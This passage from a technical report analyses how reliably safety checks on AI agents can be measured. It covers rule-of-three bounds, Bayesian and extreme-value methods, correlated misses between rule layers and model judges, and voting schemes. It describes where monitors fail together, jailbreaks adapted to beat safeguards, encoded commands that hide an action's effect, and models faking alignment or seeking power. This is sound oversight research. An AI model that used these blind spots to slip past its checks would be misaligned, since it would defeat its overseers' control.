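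The bound also does not apply to an agent's honest mistakes, such as those in the stress test with ambiguous instructions, where auto mode let 81% of unsafe actions run.

### A test that contains no bad run

In the previous section's example of mixed runs, 1% of runs have a residual rate of 0.01 and the others have a rate of zero, so the average is 0.0001. A developer who tests 100 runs of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of drawing none with the 0.01 rate. The developer then sees no failures in 100,000 steps, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.00003, less than a third of the true average. The bound is therefore too low in more than a third of such tests, although it should be too low in at most 5% of them.

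Shorter tests can do worse. After 31 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is just below the true average, and 73% of tests of that size are clean. Longer tests can also give a bound that is too low. With 299 runs, the chance of drawing no bad run is just under 5%, but the chance of drawing exactly one is 15%. One bad run contains about ten misses, so the bound would be about 17/299,000, or 0.00006, still below the true average.

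A test can also overestimate the average miss rate if it happens to include too many bad runs. Of tests with 100 runs, 26% include at least two bad ones. Two bad runs produce about 20 misses, and treating these misses as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.00012 to 0.00031, which is entirely above the true average.

The remedy is to count runs instead of steps. If the runs are independent, 100 clean runs of 1,000 steps each give 95% confidence that at most 3% of such runs contain an executed unsafe action. The true share is about 1%, so this bound is correct, and it doesn't depend on how the steps within a run are linked. The bound applies to P, the chance of at least one miss in a run of that length. It limits r much less tightly, because a single bad run could contain any number of misses.

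The chance of finding a miss also depends on how a developer divides the test into runs. Dividing the same 100,000 steps into 10,000 runs of ten steps would give about 100 bad runs. Each has a 10% chance of showing a miss, so the chance that the whole test is clean falls from 37% to less than 0.01%. But short runs would find nothing if misses came from errors that build up over hundreds of steps. A test with many short runs and fewer full-length ones covers both possibilities.

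### Limits on showing very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for a critical system in an airliner was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This was reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

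They noted one exception, which is that testing takes far less time when the tester can supply inputs much faster than the system receives them in use. If a system receives one input a month in use but can process one every tenth of a second in testing, the time needed falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Flight control software already receives ten or more inputs a second in use, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

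A developer can test an agent's safety check quickly by storing proposed actions and replaying them to many copies of the classifier at once. If a verdict takes one second, 1,000 copies can judge 30 million actions in a little over eight hours. Determining whether each verdict was right is the expensive part, which Butler and Finelli mention in passing. Replaying stored actions also doesn't show what the agent would have done after a denial, so it can't measure the effect of retries.

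The calculation assumes a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli point out that if the rate changes during a mission, the tester has to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which takes even more testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. If the observer begins with no information about the rate and the system then works for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it works for a further time t is

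t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for time t₀ without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ without failure. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion. Similarly, an agent with 30 million clean steps has a 0.33% chance of a miss in its next 100,000 steps. This is lower than the 1% from the rule of three because it is an average over all the failure rates that are still possible, while the 1% is based on the highest rate that the clean steps don't rule out.

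A stronger prior belief would reduce the amount of testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify one strong enough. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million, an observer must have been nearly that confident before the testing began. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify such confidence. If all n products of a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

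Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In one data set Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as some of Apollo's attacks on auto mode showed, and the earlier clean results then no longer apply to the current system. A developer who updates a check every few weeks may never collect 30 million clean steps on any one version.

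According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its strictest level, but also recognizes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

One reply to Littlewood and Strigini is that an assessor often has some prior evidence, but not enough to specify a belief about every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a partial belief, such as 75% confidence that the rate is no higher than some ambitious goal. Of all the priors compatible with that belief, the assessor then uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

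For a clean test of n independent steps, the worst case is easy to find. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the bound the assessor wants to establish. The good systems should look as bad as possible, so the method gives all of them the rate ε. The bad ones should be as hard to expose as possible, so their rate is just above b. The confidence that the rate is below b is then

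θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nb)).

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a prior confidence of θ = 0.75, a goal of ε = 1 in 100,000 and a bound of b = 1 in 10,000. With these values, the formula requires about 20,500 clean tests for 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three. It would require 8,300 with 90% prior confidence and 33,000 with 50%, which is more than the rule of three requires. For a bound of 1 in 10 million and a goal ten times lower, all these test counts grow by a factor of 1,000.

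Salako and Zhao then drop the assumption of independence. Their model has two parameters, the failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ = x, the tests are independent. If λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first. A system with x = 0.0001 would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999, and tests after the first would add no information.

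With the same numbers and a 5% prior probability that failures are positively linked, the worst-case confidence rises at first, peaks at about 90% after some 36,000 clean tests, and then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 43% after 300,000. A perfect record eventually becomes evidence that something is wrong with the test, because after 300,000 tests a good system with a failure rate of one in 100,000 would probably have failed at least once, while a bad system whose failures all come together would still pass every test.

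Salako and Zhao mention two ways that tests could misleadingly show no failures: the test cases are too easy, or the procedure for judging the results overlooks failures. Both are plausible for agents. A developer can check for the second by planting known unsafe actions in the records and counting how many the reviewers find. A few isolated failures can be reassuring, because they rule out the extreme case in which every failure leads to another. With some failures in the record, the worst-case confidence can approach 100% as testing continues, though each failure increases the amount of testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it more.

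Confidence doesn't collapse if the system might be entirely free of faults. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 70% confident that a nuclear reactor's protection system has no faults. With a 5% prior probability of linked failures, the worst-case confidence would level off at 0.70/(0.70 + 0.05), or 93%. Assuming that a system might be fault-free may be defensible for a simple rule, such as a sandbox setting that cuts off all network access, but not for a language model that judges whether a user has consented. Salako and Zhao decline to make this assumption for self-driving cars because those also rely on machine learning.

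The method makes the assessor's assumptions explicit, but the 75% confidence has to come from elsewhere. Published miss rates for these checks range from 0.7% to 70%, which hardly justifies that much confidence in a residual rate of one in a hundred million. The model of linked failures also connects only neighbouring tests and keeps the failure rate constant, so it can't represent a hidden error that causes a miss hundreds of steps later.

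### Importance sampling

Another way to study rare failures is importance sampling, which means testing mostly where failures are likely and then correcting for having done so. Each test case gets a weight equal to its share of real work divided by its share of the test. The estimate of r is the sum of the failed cases' weights divided by the total number of test cases.

Suppose one step in 1,000 of an agent's work follows a vague instruction to delete something. A developer tests 1,000 such steps and 1,000 ordinary ones. The vague steps make up half of the test but a thousandth of real work, so each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 20 of them end in an executed unsafe action and none of the ordinary ones does, the estimate is

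r = 20 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.00002,

or one in 50,000. A test on ordinary work would need about a million steps to find as many failures.

The result depends on how common vague instructions are assumed to be. If the true share were one in 200, r would be five times higher. The result also gives little information about the rest of the agent's work. By the rule of three, 1,000 ordinary steps without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in such steps, which is 150 times the estimate. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure known dangers, but it doesn't make it easier to rule out failures in steps that looked safe.

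### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain near-failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these to predict failures too rare for the test to show. A language model chooses its output partly at random, so the same query can give a harmless answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. Even when every answer in a test is harmless, p varies from query to query, and its highest values show how close the model came to giving a harmful answer.

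The method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each query in the test, by repeated sampling or by reading the model's own output probabilities.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries expected in real use, and convert it back to a probability.

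The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the upper tail of the scores takes this shape. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the most dangerous query in 100 has p = 0.000001 and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 0.0001, that factor is two thirds. Extending the line gives p = 0.002 for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and p = 0.017 for the most dangerous of 100,000.

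Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, taken on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The new method's predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method's.

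They also predicted the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries, which corresponds to P for a run. Their predictions from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the simpler method. A developer can use a forecast this rough to see that a failure is likely at large scale, but not to establish that r is below one in ten million when the acceptable limit is close to that.

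A third experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in tests where no instruction had yet made the bad answer the more likely one. Those are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

The method makes two independence assumptions that limit its use for agents. Jones and colleagues draw the test queries and the later queries independently from the same source. They also treat the outputs as independent once the queries are fixed, so they calculate the chance of at least one harmful output as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n). Neither assumption holds for successive steps of one run, where a mistake at one step can change all the later ones. The method could treat whole runs as its units, but that would require repeating each run many times from the same starting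 point.

Extrapolation also requires the test to include at least the beginning of the dangerous tail. In the example of mixed runs, a test with no bad run contains only runs with a failure rate of zero, so there is nothing to extrapolate. The same applies to a new kind of attack that the test did not include. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour, and their forecasts extended the test by at most a factor of 1,000.

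The method might work better for a check on its own. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier answers with a single token, so Anthropic could read off the probability of "allow" for each unsafe action in a test without sampling repeatedly. If the classifier blocked all of them but came close to allowing a few, those near misses would help predict how often it fails on a larger number of similar actions. The second stage reasons before it answers, so measuring its probabilities would take many repetitions. Ten are too few, because an attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers per query in their most realistic test, and 500 where harmful answers were rare.

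They suggest continuing the measurements during deployment so that the forecast reflects changes in use. A developer could record how close the check came to allowing each action it blocked. This record would not include unsafe actions that never reached the check.

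## When several checks miss the same action

Testing safety checks separately doesn't show how often they all miss the same unsafe action. A developer might combine several mediocre checks because showing that one check has a very low miss rate takes an enormous test, while a few hundred test cases are enough to measure a miss rate of 10%. If two checks each miss 10% of unsafe actions and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten layers of protection that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together, even though each layer's own failure rate is the same in both situations.

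### Actions that are hard for every check

Two checks can miss the same actions without influencing each other, because some actions are harder to judge than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended their model to programs developed by different methods. The same derivation applies to safety checks.

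Let θ_A(x) be the probability that check A misses the unsafe action x. The miss rate m_A is the average of θ_A(x) over the unsafe actions that reach the check. Suppose that for any one action, the verdicts of checks A and B are independent. Both then miss x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over all unsafe actions gives

joint miss rate = E[θ_A θ_B] = m_A m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if actions that are harder than average for A also tend to be harder than average for B.

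If both checks come from the same development process, θ_A and θ_B are the same function, and their covariance is the variance of θ. This variance is positive unless every action is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that, as a result, both checks miss the same action more often than the product of their miss rates. In Littlewood and Miller's model, the development processes differ, so the covariance can also be zero or negative.

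For example, suppose that 10% of unsafe actions are hard, and that check A misses 82% of these and 2% of the others. Its miss rate is 10%. Each of the following second checks also has a miss rate of 10%:

| Second check | Misses among hard actions | Misses among other actions | Joint miss rate with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as A | 82% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Equally good at both kinds | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
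| Opposite strengths | 0% | 11.1% | 0.2% |

A developer who compared only the miss rates would rate all three equally. To tell them apart, the developer has to run both checks on the same actions. The covariance is then the observed joint miss rate minus the product of the two miss rates. Dividing it by √(m_A(1 − m_A)m_B(1 − m_B)) gives their correlation, φ, which is 0 if the misses are independent and at most 1.

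### Common causes in other engineered systems

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. They ran the programs on a million test inputs, and several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts. Supporters of using multiple program versions criticized the experiment's methods, and Knight and Leveson replied in 1990. The experiment covered a single problem, so its failure rates don't transfer to other software. But it is strong evidence that writing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent.

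Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with the beta factor, β. It is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause and so affect the other components too. For n checks that each miss a share m of unsafe actions, the joint miss rate is then roughly

βm + ((1 − β)m)^n.

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first does not change. In Dung and Mai's example of ten layers, a β of 5% would raise the probability that all ten fail from one in ten billion to one in 200. An eleventh layer with the same weakness would barely lower that probability.

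The formula assumes that a common cause defeats every check at once. In the difficulty model, a hard action can get past two checks and still be caught by a third. Either way, the shared part of the failure rate has to be estimated from data on how the checks perform on the same actions.

### One rule layer and four model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides such data for checks on agent actions. The test set contains 1,119 labelled actions, of which a check should block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180. One of the five checks is a layer of 174 rules that search an action's text for patterns. It comes from AgentTrust, a safety system that Yang also developed. The other four are language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

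The rules alone missed 13.4% of the 560 unsafe actions, and Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5%. Their joint miss rates were:

| Pair | Predicted by multiplication | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. This corresponds to a φ of 0.43 and a β of about 0.46.

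Yang expresses these results as a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product. This is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would have the same joint miss rate. For the rules and Opus, it is ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119), or about 2.1. For Haiku and Opus, it is ln(0.0518)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Paying for a second judge therefore bought about a third of an independent layer.

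The measure can be misleading if one check is much weaker than the other. Complete overlap gives n = 1 when the miss rates are equal, but a higher number when they are unequal. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of unsafe actions. Paired with a judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97, which makes the two checks look almost independent. But complete overlap would have given 1.83 to 1.88, so the score is very weak evidence of independence.

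Other pairs followed the same pattern. If a verdict of "review" counts as a miss, any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules with any one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs that combined a judge from DeepSeek, a third vendor, with each of the other four were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

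The judges' own miss rates were much less stable. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 unsafe actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later collection. The model that answers can also change without notice. The older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to Opus 5, and in 36 of those 50 the only sign was a field in the call record. But when Yang repeated the measurement with fixed versions, two judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers.

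Overlap between checks reduces false alarms, because a stack blocks an action if any one of its checks blocks it. Haiku, Opus and Sonnet 5 wrongly blocked 18, 16 and 4 of the 379 safe actions. A stack of all three would wrongly block 18 (4.7%) if the errors overlapped completely, and 38 (10%) if none overlapped.

It is less certain that the rules' misses are nearly independent of the judges' than that the judges' misses overlap. The rules' developers had tuned them on 300 of the actions and patched them after testing on another 630. On the remaining 189, mostly about cloud services and other areas that the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 46 of 87 unsafe actions. Within each of these three groups, the rules and each judge missed the same actions slightly more often than expected by chance, though the data are too sparse to be sure. Combining the groups hides this pattern, because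 the group that was hardest for the rules was fairly easy for the Claude judges. Yang found no clear link between the rules' misses and the judges' but doesn't claim that they are independent.

A test on 558 risky shell commands from another team's data gave a weaker result for the rules. Every check missed most of the commands, and when rules were paired with a judge, their misses were slightly closer to complete overlap than to independence.

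The checks were also given only the action, not the user's request, so the test doesn't cover errors about whether the user had consented. Those errors caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. Text patterns can't interpret a vague request, so they could prevent these errors only by blocking an action regardless of what the user wanted.

### A more accurate check that added nothing

Yang took each of the four possible stacks of three judges and counted the actions that the stack missed but an added check caught. Across the four stacks, the rules caught 86 of these actions and the remaining judge caught 22, with "review" counted as a miss.

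Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the improved rules caught the same 86 actions. The crude list of 50 patterns caught nine, despite missing 86% of unsafe actions on its own. A check's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much it will add to a stack.

The pack didn't help because it caught actions that the judges already caught. With "review" counted as a catch, it cut the rules' misses in the cloud group from 46 to 29 of 87, but all four judges had already blocked those 17 actions. The published figures imply that Haiku missed four actions in this group. If its misses were independent of the rules' misses, the expected number of joint misses would have fallen from 2.1 to 1.3, but the actual number stayed at two. In the covariance formula, the product m_A m_B fell and the covariance rose by the same amount.

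This was only one rule pack, and nearly all its effect came from one group of actions, so other new rules might do better. A developer could write rules specifically for unsafe actions that the judges missed. This would probably lower the rules' own miss rate less, because there are fewer of these actions, but each action they caught would lower the joint miss rate.

### How "review" verdicts change the result

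GPT-5.5 responded to 47 of the 560 unsafe actions with "review", which refers the decision to a person. The rules did this 3 times, and the other judges between 2 and 17 times. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of unsafe actions and was the most accurate judge if these verdicts count as catches, but it missed 9.8% and was about average if they count as misses.

Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the scoring, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when "review" counted as a catch. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges appeared to catch 21 more actions, but it had only marked 8 of these for review. Its misses also seemed only weakly correlated with those of the other judges, with φ between 0.15 and 0.25. Counting "review" as a miss raised φ to at least 0.33 for every pair of judges and halved the apparent benefit of using a judge from another company.

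A referral that no person is there to handle still stops the action, unless the system lets actions run when nobody answers. Claude Code doesn't let them run in unattended sessions, so Yang's argument that such a referral contributes nothing doesn't apply there.

### Shared difficulty or a shared mechanism

Judges may miss the same action because language models share a particular weakness. In that case, a developer can add a different kind of check, which should catch it. But some actions are hard for any check, perhaps because their text doesn't reveal their effects, and even a very different check may miss those.

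Yang tried to separate the two by scoring each action's difficulty for a pair of judges according to how many of the other checks missed it. Difficulty then accounted for between 32% and 62% of the joint misses beyond those that independence predicts:

| Checks used to score difficulty | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 54% | 62% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 32% | 48% |

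Adding the rules lowers the estimate because their misses are a weak indicator of which actions are hard for judges. With only judges, though, if all language models shared a blind spot, the other two judges would also miss the actions in it, and the method would count those actions as difficult. A score based on two or three checks measures difficulty only roughly, so the remaining share isn't evidence of a common mechanism either.

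Yang also tested whether hidden commands caused the overlap in misses, by marking the 65 unsafe actions whose text used encoding or indirect commands to hide what they did. Pairs of judges jointly missed these actions less often than other unsafe actions. This result doesn't support the explanation, but the test is weak because no pair jointly missed more than three of the marked actions.

The way developers train models may also create shared weaknesses. Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels shared five of these conditions, including a sudden jump in capability and a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalized from its safety training in a dangerous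 way. Other methods overlapped less. For example, debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, shared only that condition with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table shows whether a method could fail under a condition, but not how likely either the condition or the failure is, so readers can't calculate a covariance from it. The table does suggest why judges from different companies might miss the same actions, since most large developers use some of the same training methods.

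### Predicting a stack from its parts

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied seven safeguards that protect a chatbot against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model fulfil harmful requests. An attacker adapted the prompts to each safeguard, whereas Yang gave every check the same fixed actions. An attack on the same request could also succeed in one run and fail in the next.

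The researchers attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 requests and compared which requests got through. For the 15 pairs that excluded the strongest safeguard, the correlation (φ) was between 0.49 and 0.65. Two separate attack runs on the chatbot with no safeguard had a φ of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that level. These results therefore don't clearly show that the safeguards had common weaknesses.

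Much of the overlap came from the requests themselves, since the chatbot answered some far more readily than others. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded without safeguards reduced the average φ by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On a second chatbot that refused more often, the same adjustment reduced φ by only 34%. As in Yang's study, the share of the overlap due to difficulty depended on the setting.

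When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all the safeguards the same 800 prompts, the correlation (φ) between the results of two of them was exactly 1. Neither had blocked any prompts, so their results always matched those of the unprotected chatbot. Because a high correlation can mean that two checks are inactive, a test of a stack should include a run without any checks.

The researchers also attacked complete stacks. For a stack of six safeguards, they predicted that 47% of requests would get through, because that share had got past all six in separate attacks. In the actual stack, 57% got through. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between safeguards. The best of the six alone let 65% through.

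The prediction method may account for part of it. Without safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded, but with a φ of 0.62 between runs, the same request succeeds in both of two separate runs only 67% of the time (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). The method would therefore predict a seven-point improvement from two safeguards that do nothing. Developers of agent checks can avoid this error by comparing verdicts on identical actions, as Yang did.

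The results for harmless prompts are better evidence of interactions between safeguards, because they didn't depend on an attacker's luck. All seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard refused on its own. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the chatbot's instructions, so the others work with altered text. Agent checks that only approve or block an action would not interact in this way.

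An attacker can also change how much protection the stack gives. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of attempts in the main experiment but 19% when the attacker used a different method. Yang's test had no attacker, so its result of two equivalent layers for the rules and a judge might not hold against someone who could learn the rules and avoid them.

### Several votes on one action

The second stage of Claude Code's classifier can withdraw a flag raised by the first, so the two stages don't form a stack. An unsafe action runs if either stage allows it. The combined miss rate is therefore the sum of the two stages' miss rates minus the rate at which both miss the same action, so overlapping misses lower it.

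More generally, a developer can ask n checkers to vote and let an action run if at least k approve. Setting k = n gives a stack. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, use such a vote to filter a chatbot's answers. If fewer than k checkers approve an answer, the chatbot writes a new one. If each checker approves a bad answer with probability a, independently of the others, the bad answer passes with probability

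p = Σ C(n, i) a^i (1 − a)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Watts and Sokol also calculate a second version in which each bad answer has its own approval rate, and average p over the answers. This is the difficulty model applied to votes.

They tested both versions on a customer service chatbot that was supposed to keep a passcode secret. In a preliminary sample, 22% of its answers revealed something about the passcode, and a single checker approved 18% of those. They then used six checkers and collected 1,000 approved answers. The independent formula predicted that 2.2% of these would be unsafe, and the formula with varying difficulty predicted 4.2%. The actual figure was 3.2%. (The paper states a threshold of four approvals, but its predictions match its formulas only with a threshold of three.)

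The independent formula did worse than this comparison suggests. The chatbot gave fewer unsafe answers than in the preliminary sample, only 168 out of 1,137. The checkers approved 32 of those 168:

| | Share of unsafe answers approved |
|---|---|
| One checker, preliminary sample | 18% |
| Six checkers, predicted with independent votes | 8% |
| Six checkers, predicted with varying difficulty | 16% |
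| Six checkers, observed | 19% |

The vote apparently caught no more unsafe answers than a single checker would have. It almost eliminated false alarms, rejecting one of 969 safe answers, while a single checker rejected about 5% in the preliminary sample. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers but also caused more false alarms.

The earlier example of hard actions shows why voting can achieve so little. A check that misses 82% of hard actions and 2% of the others has an overall miss rate of 10%. A majority vote of five copies still misses 9.6%, because the majority is almost always wrong about the hard actions. If the votes were independent and all actions equally difficult, the rate would fall to 0.9%. In the example with hard actions, requiring all five copies to approve would reduce the miss rate to 3.7%.

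Watts and Sokol prove that if the answer checkers are most likely to approve is safe, the failure rate falls exponentially as the amount of checking increases. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that this answer is safe when the number of possible answers is huge. Similarly, adding votes on a single unsafe action helps only if each vote is more likely to block the action than allow it. If each independent vote allows it 60% of the time, a majority of five allows it 68% of the time and a majority of 101 allows it 98% of the time.

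### A million steps without an error

Voting worked much better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made new calls to GPT-4.1-mini, giving it the strategy, the current position and the previous move, until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes.

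If each vote is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong votes agree, the correct answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes produces a wrong move about once in a million steps, so the task would have a 65% chance of containing an error. A lead of three reduces the rate to one in a billion steps and the chance of any error in the task to 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

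When the model was run twice on the same 10,000 steps to test whether its errors were independent, it got no step wrong both times. This is weak evidence of independence, because at an error rate of about one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if the second run had a 25% chance of repeating each error, 6% of such tests would show no overlap.

Errors were linked in the full task. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers. Those answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the repeated errors. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

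The method tolerates some differences in difficulty between steps, as long as the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. This is plausible for the puzzle because the prompt contains everything the model needs. A safety check may lack a crucial fact, such as who owns a branch, and repeatedly give the same wrong answer. If each vote is wrong 60% of the time, the correct verdict wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes and only 8% with a lead of six. More votes then make the check less accurate, but adding information about the branch's owner could correct the error.

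## How to test whether failures are independent

The most direct test is to run two checks on the same unsafe actions and count how many both miss. It is harder to test whether failures at different steps of a run are related, because the run doesn't show what would have happened if the earlier unsafe actions had been caught.

### Two checks on the same commands

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers gives enough detail to test whether a person and a classifier miss the same commands. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Once in each session, a research vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic reports that testers blocked 143 of these commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that a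 tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the misses were independent, about 910 × 116 / 1,053 = 100 commands would get past both checks, but 110 did. The chi-squared statistic measures how surprising this gap is by adding up (observed − expected)² / expected over the four cells. Here it is about 7.9, and independent checks would produce a value that high only about once in 200 tests.

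The odds ratio measures the strength of the link. Testers approved 110 and blocked 6 of the commands that auto mode had allowed, and approved 800 and blocked 137 of those it had blocked. The odds ratio is therefore 3.1, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 7.3. The interval is wide because testers blocked only six of the commands that auto mode had allowed.

This link raises the joint miss rate only slightly, from the 9.5% that independence predicts to 10.4%. Testers approved 86% of the commands, so they would have approved most of auto mode's misses even if the failures were independent. Complete overlap would have raised the joint rate only to 11.0%. The link has a larger effect on how much a tester adds to auto mode. Independent testers would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses, but these testers caught 6.

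The test assumes 1,053 independent cases. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only twenty, each would have gone to about 53 testers, and auto mode might have given the same verdict each time a given command appeared. The test would then mostly compare the two or three commands that auto mode missed with the rest, and testers may have found them easier or harder for unrelated reasons. A correlation of 0.02 between testers who saw the same command would halve the chi-squared value to 3.9, barely above the usual threshold of 3.84. With the list of commands, an analyst could avoid this problem by resampling whole commands instead of single testers.

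### Spread of misses across runs

If steps are independent and have the same residual rate r, the number of misses in a run of n steps follows a binomial distribution, whose variance almost equals its mean, nr. A developer can count the misses in each of R such runs and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio, the dispersion index D, should be close to 1, with a standard error of about √(2/R). For 200 runs the standard error is 0.1, so a D of 1.3 would be good evidence that misses cluster.

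Suppose that a miss at one step makes a miss at any other step of the same run 1 + a times as likely. The variance formula that Khanal and colleagues derived, which is correct even though their limit on clean runs is not, then gives

D ≈ 1 + a·nr.

The test therefore depends heavily on how common misses are. The following table assumes that one miss doubles the chance of another anywhere in the run (a = 1), and gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of a significant result:

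| Average misses per run | Dispersion index D | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | a few dozen |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | about 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | about 160,000 |

Stronger clustering is easier to detect if the sample includes runs where the misses cluster. In the earlier example, where 1% of runs cause all the misses, D is about 11, but a sample of 200 runs has a 13% chance of including none of those runs and therefore no misses.

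A high D doesn't show whether some runs were riskier from the start or one miss led to others. Differences in run length can also raise D, so each run's count has to be compared with the number expected for its length. The test also ignores the order of misses. If the miss rate rises in the same way during every run, the totals still vary about as much as a binomial distribution predicts, and D stays near 1.

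### Repeats of the same task

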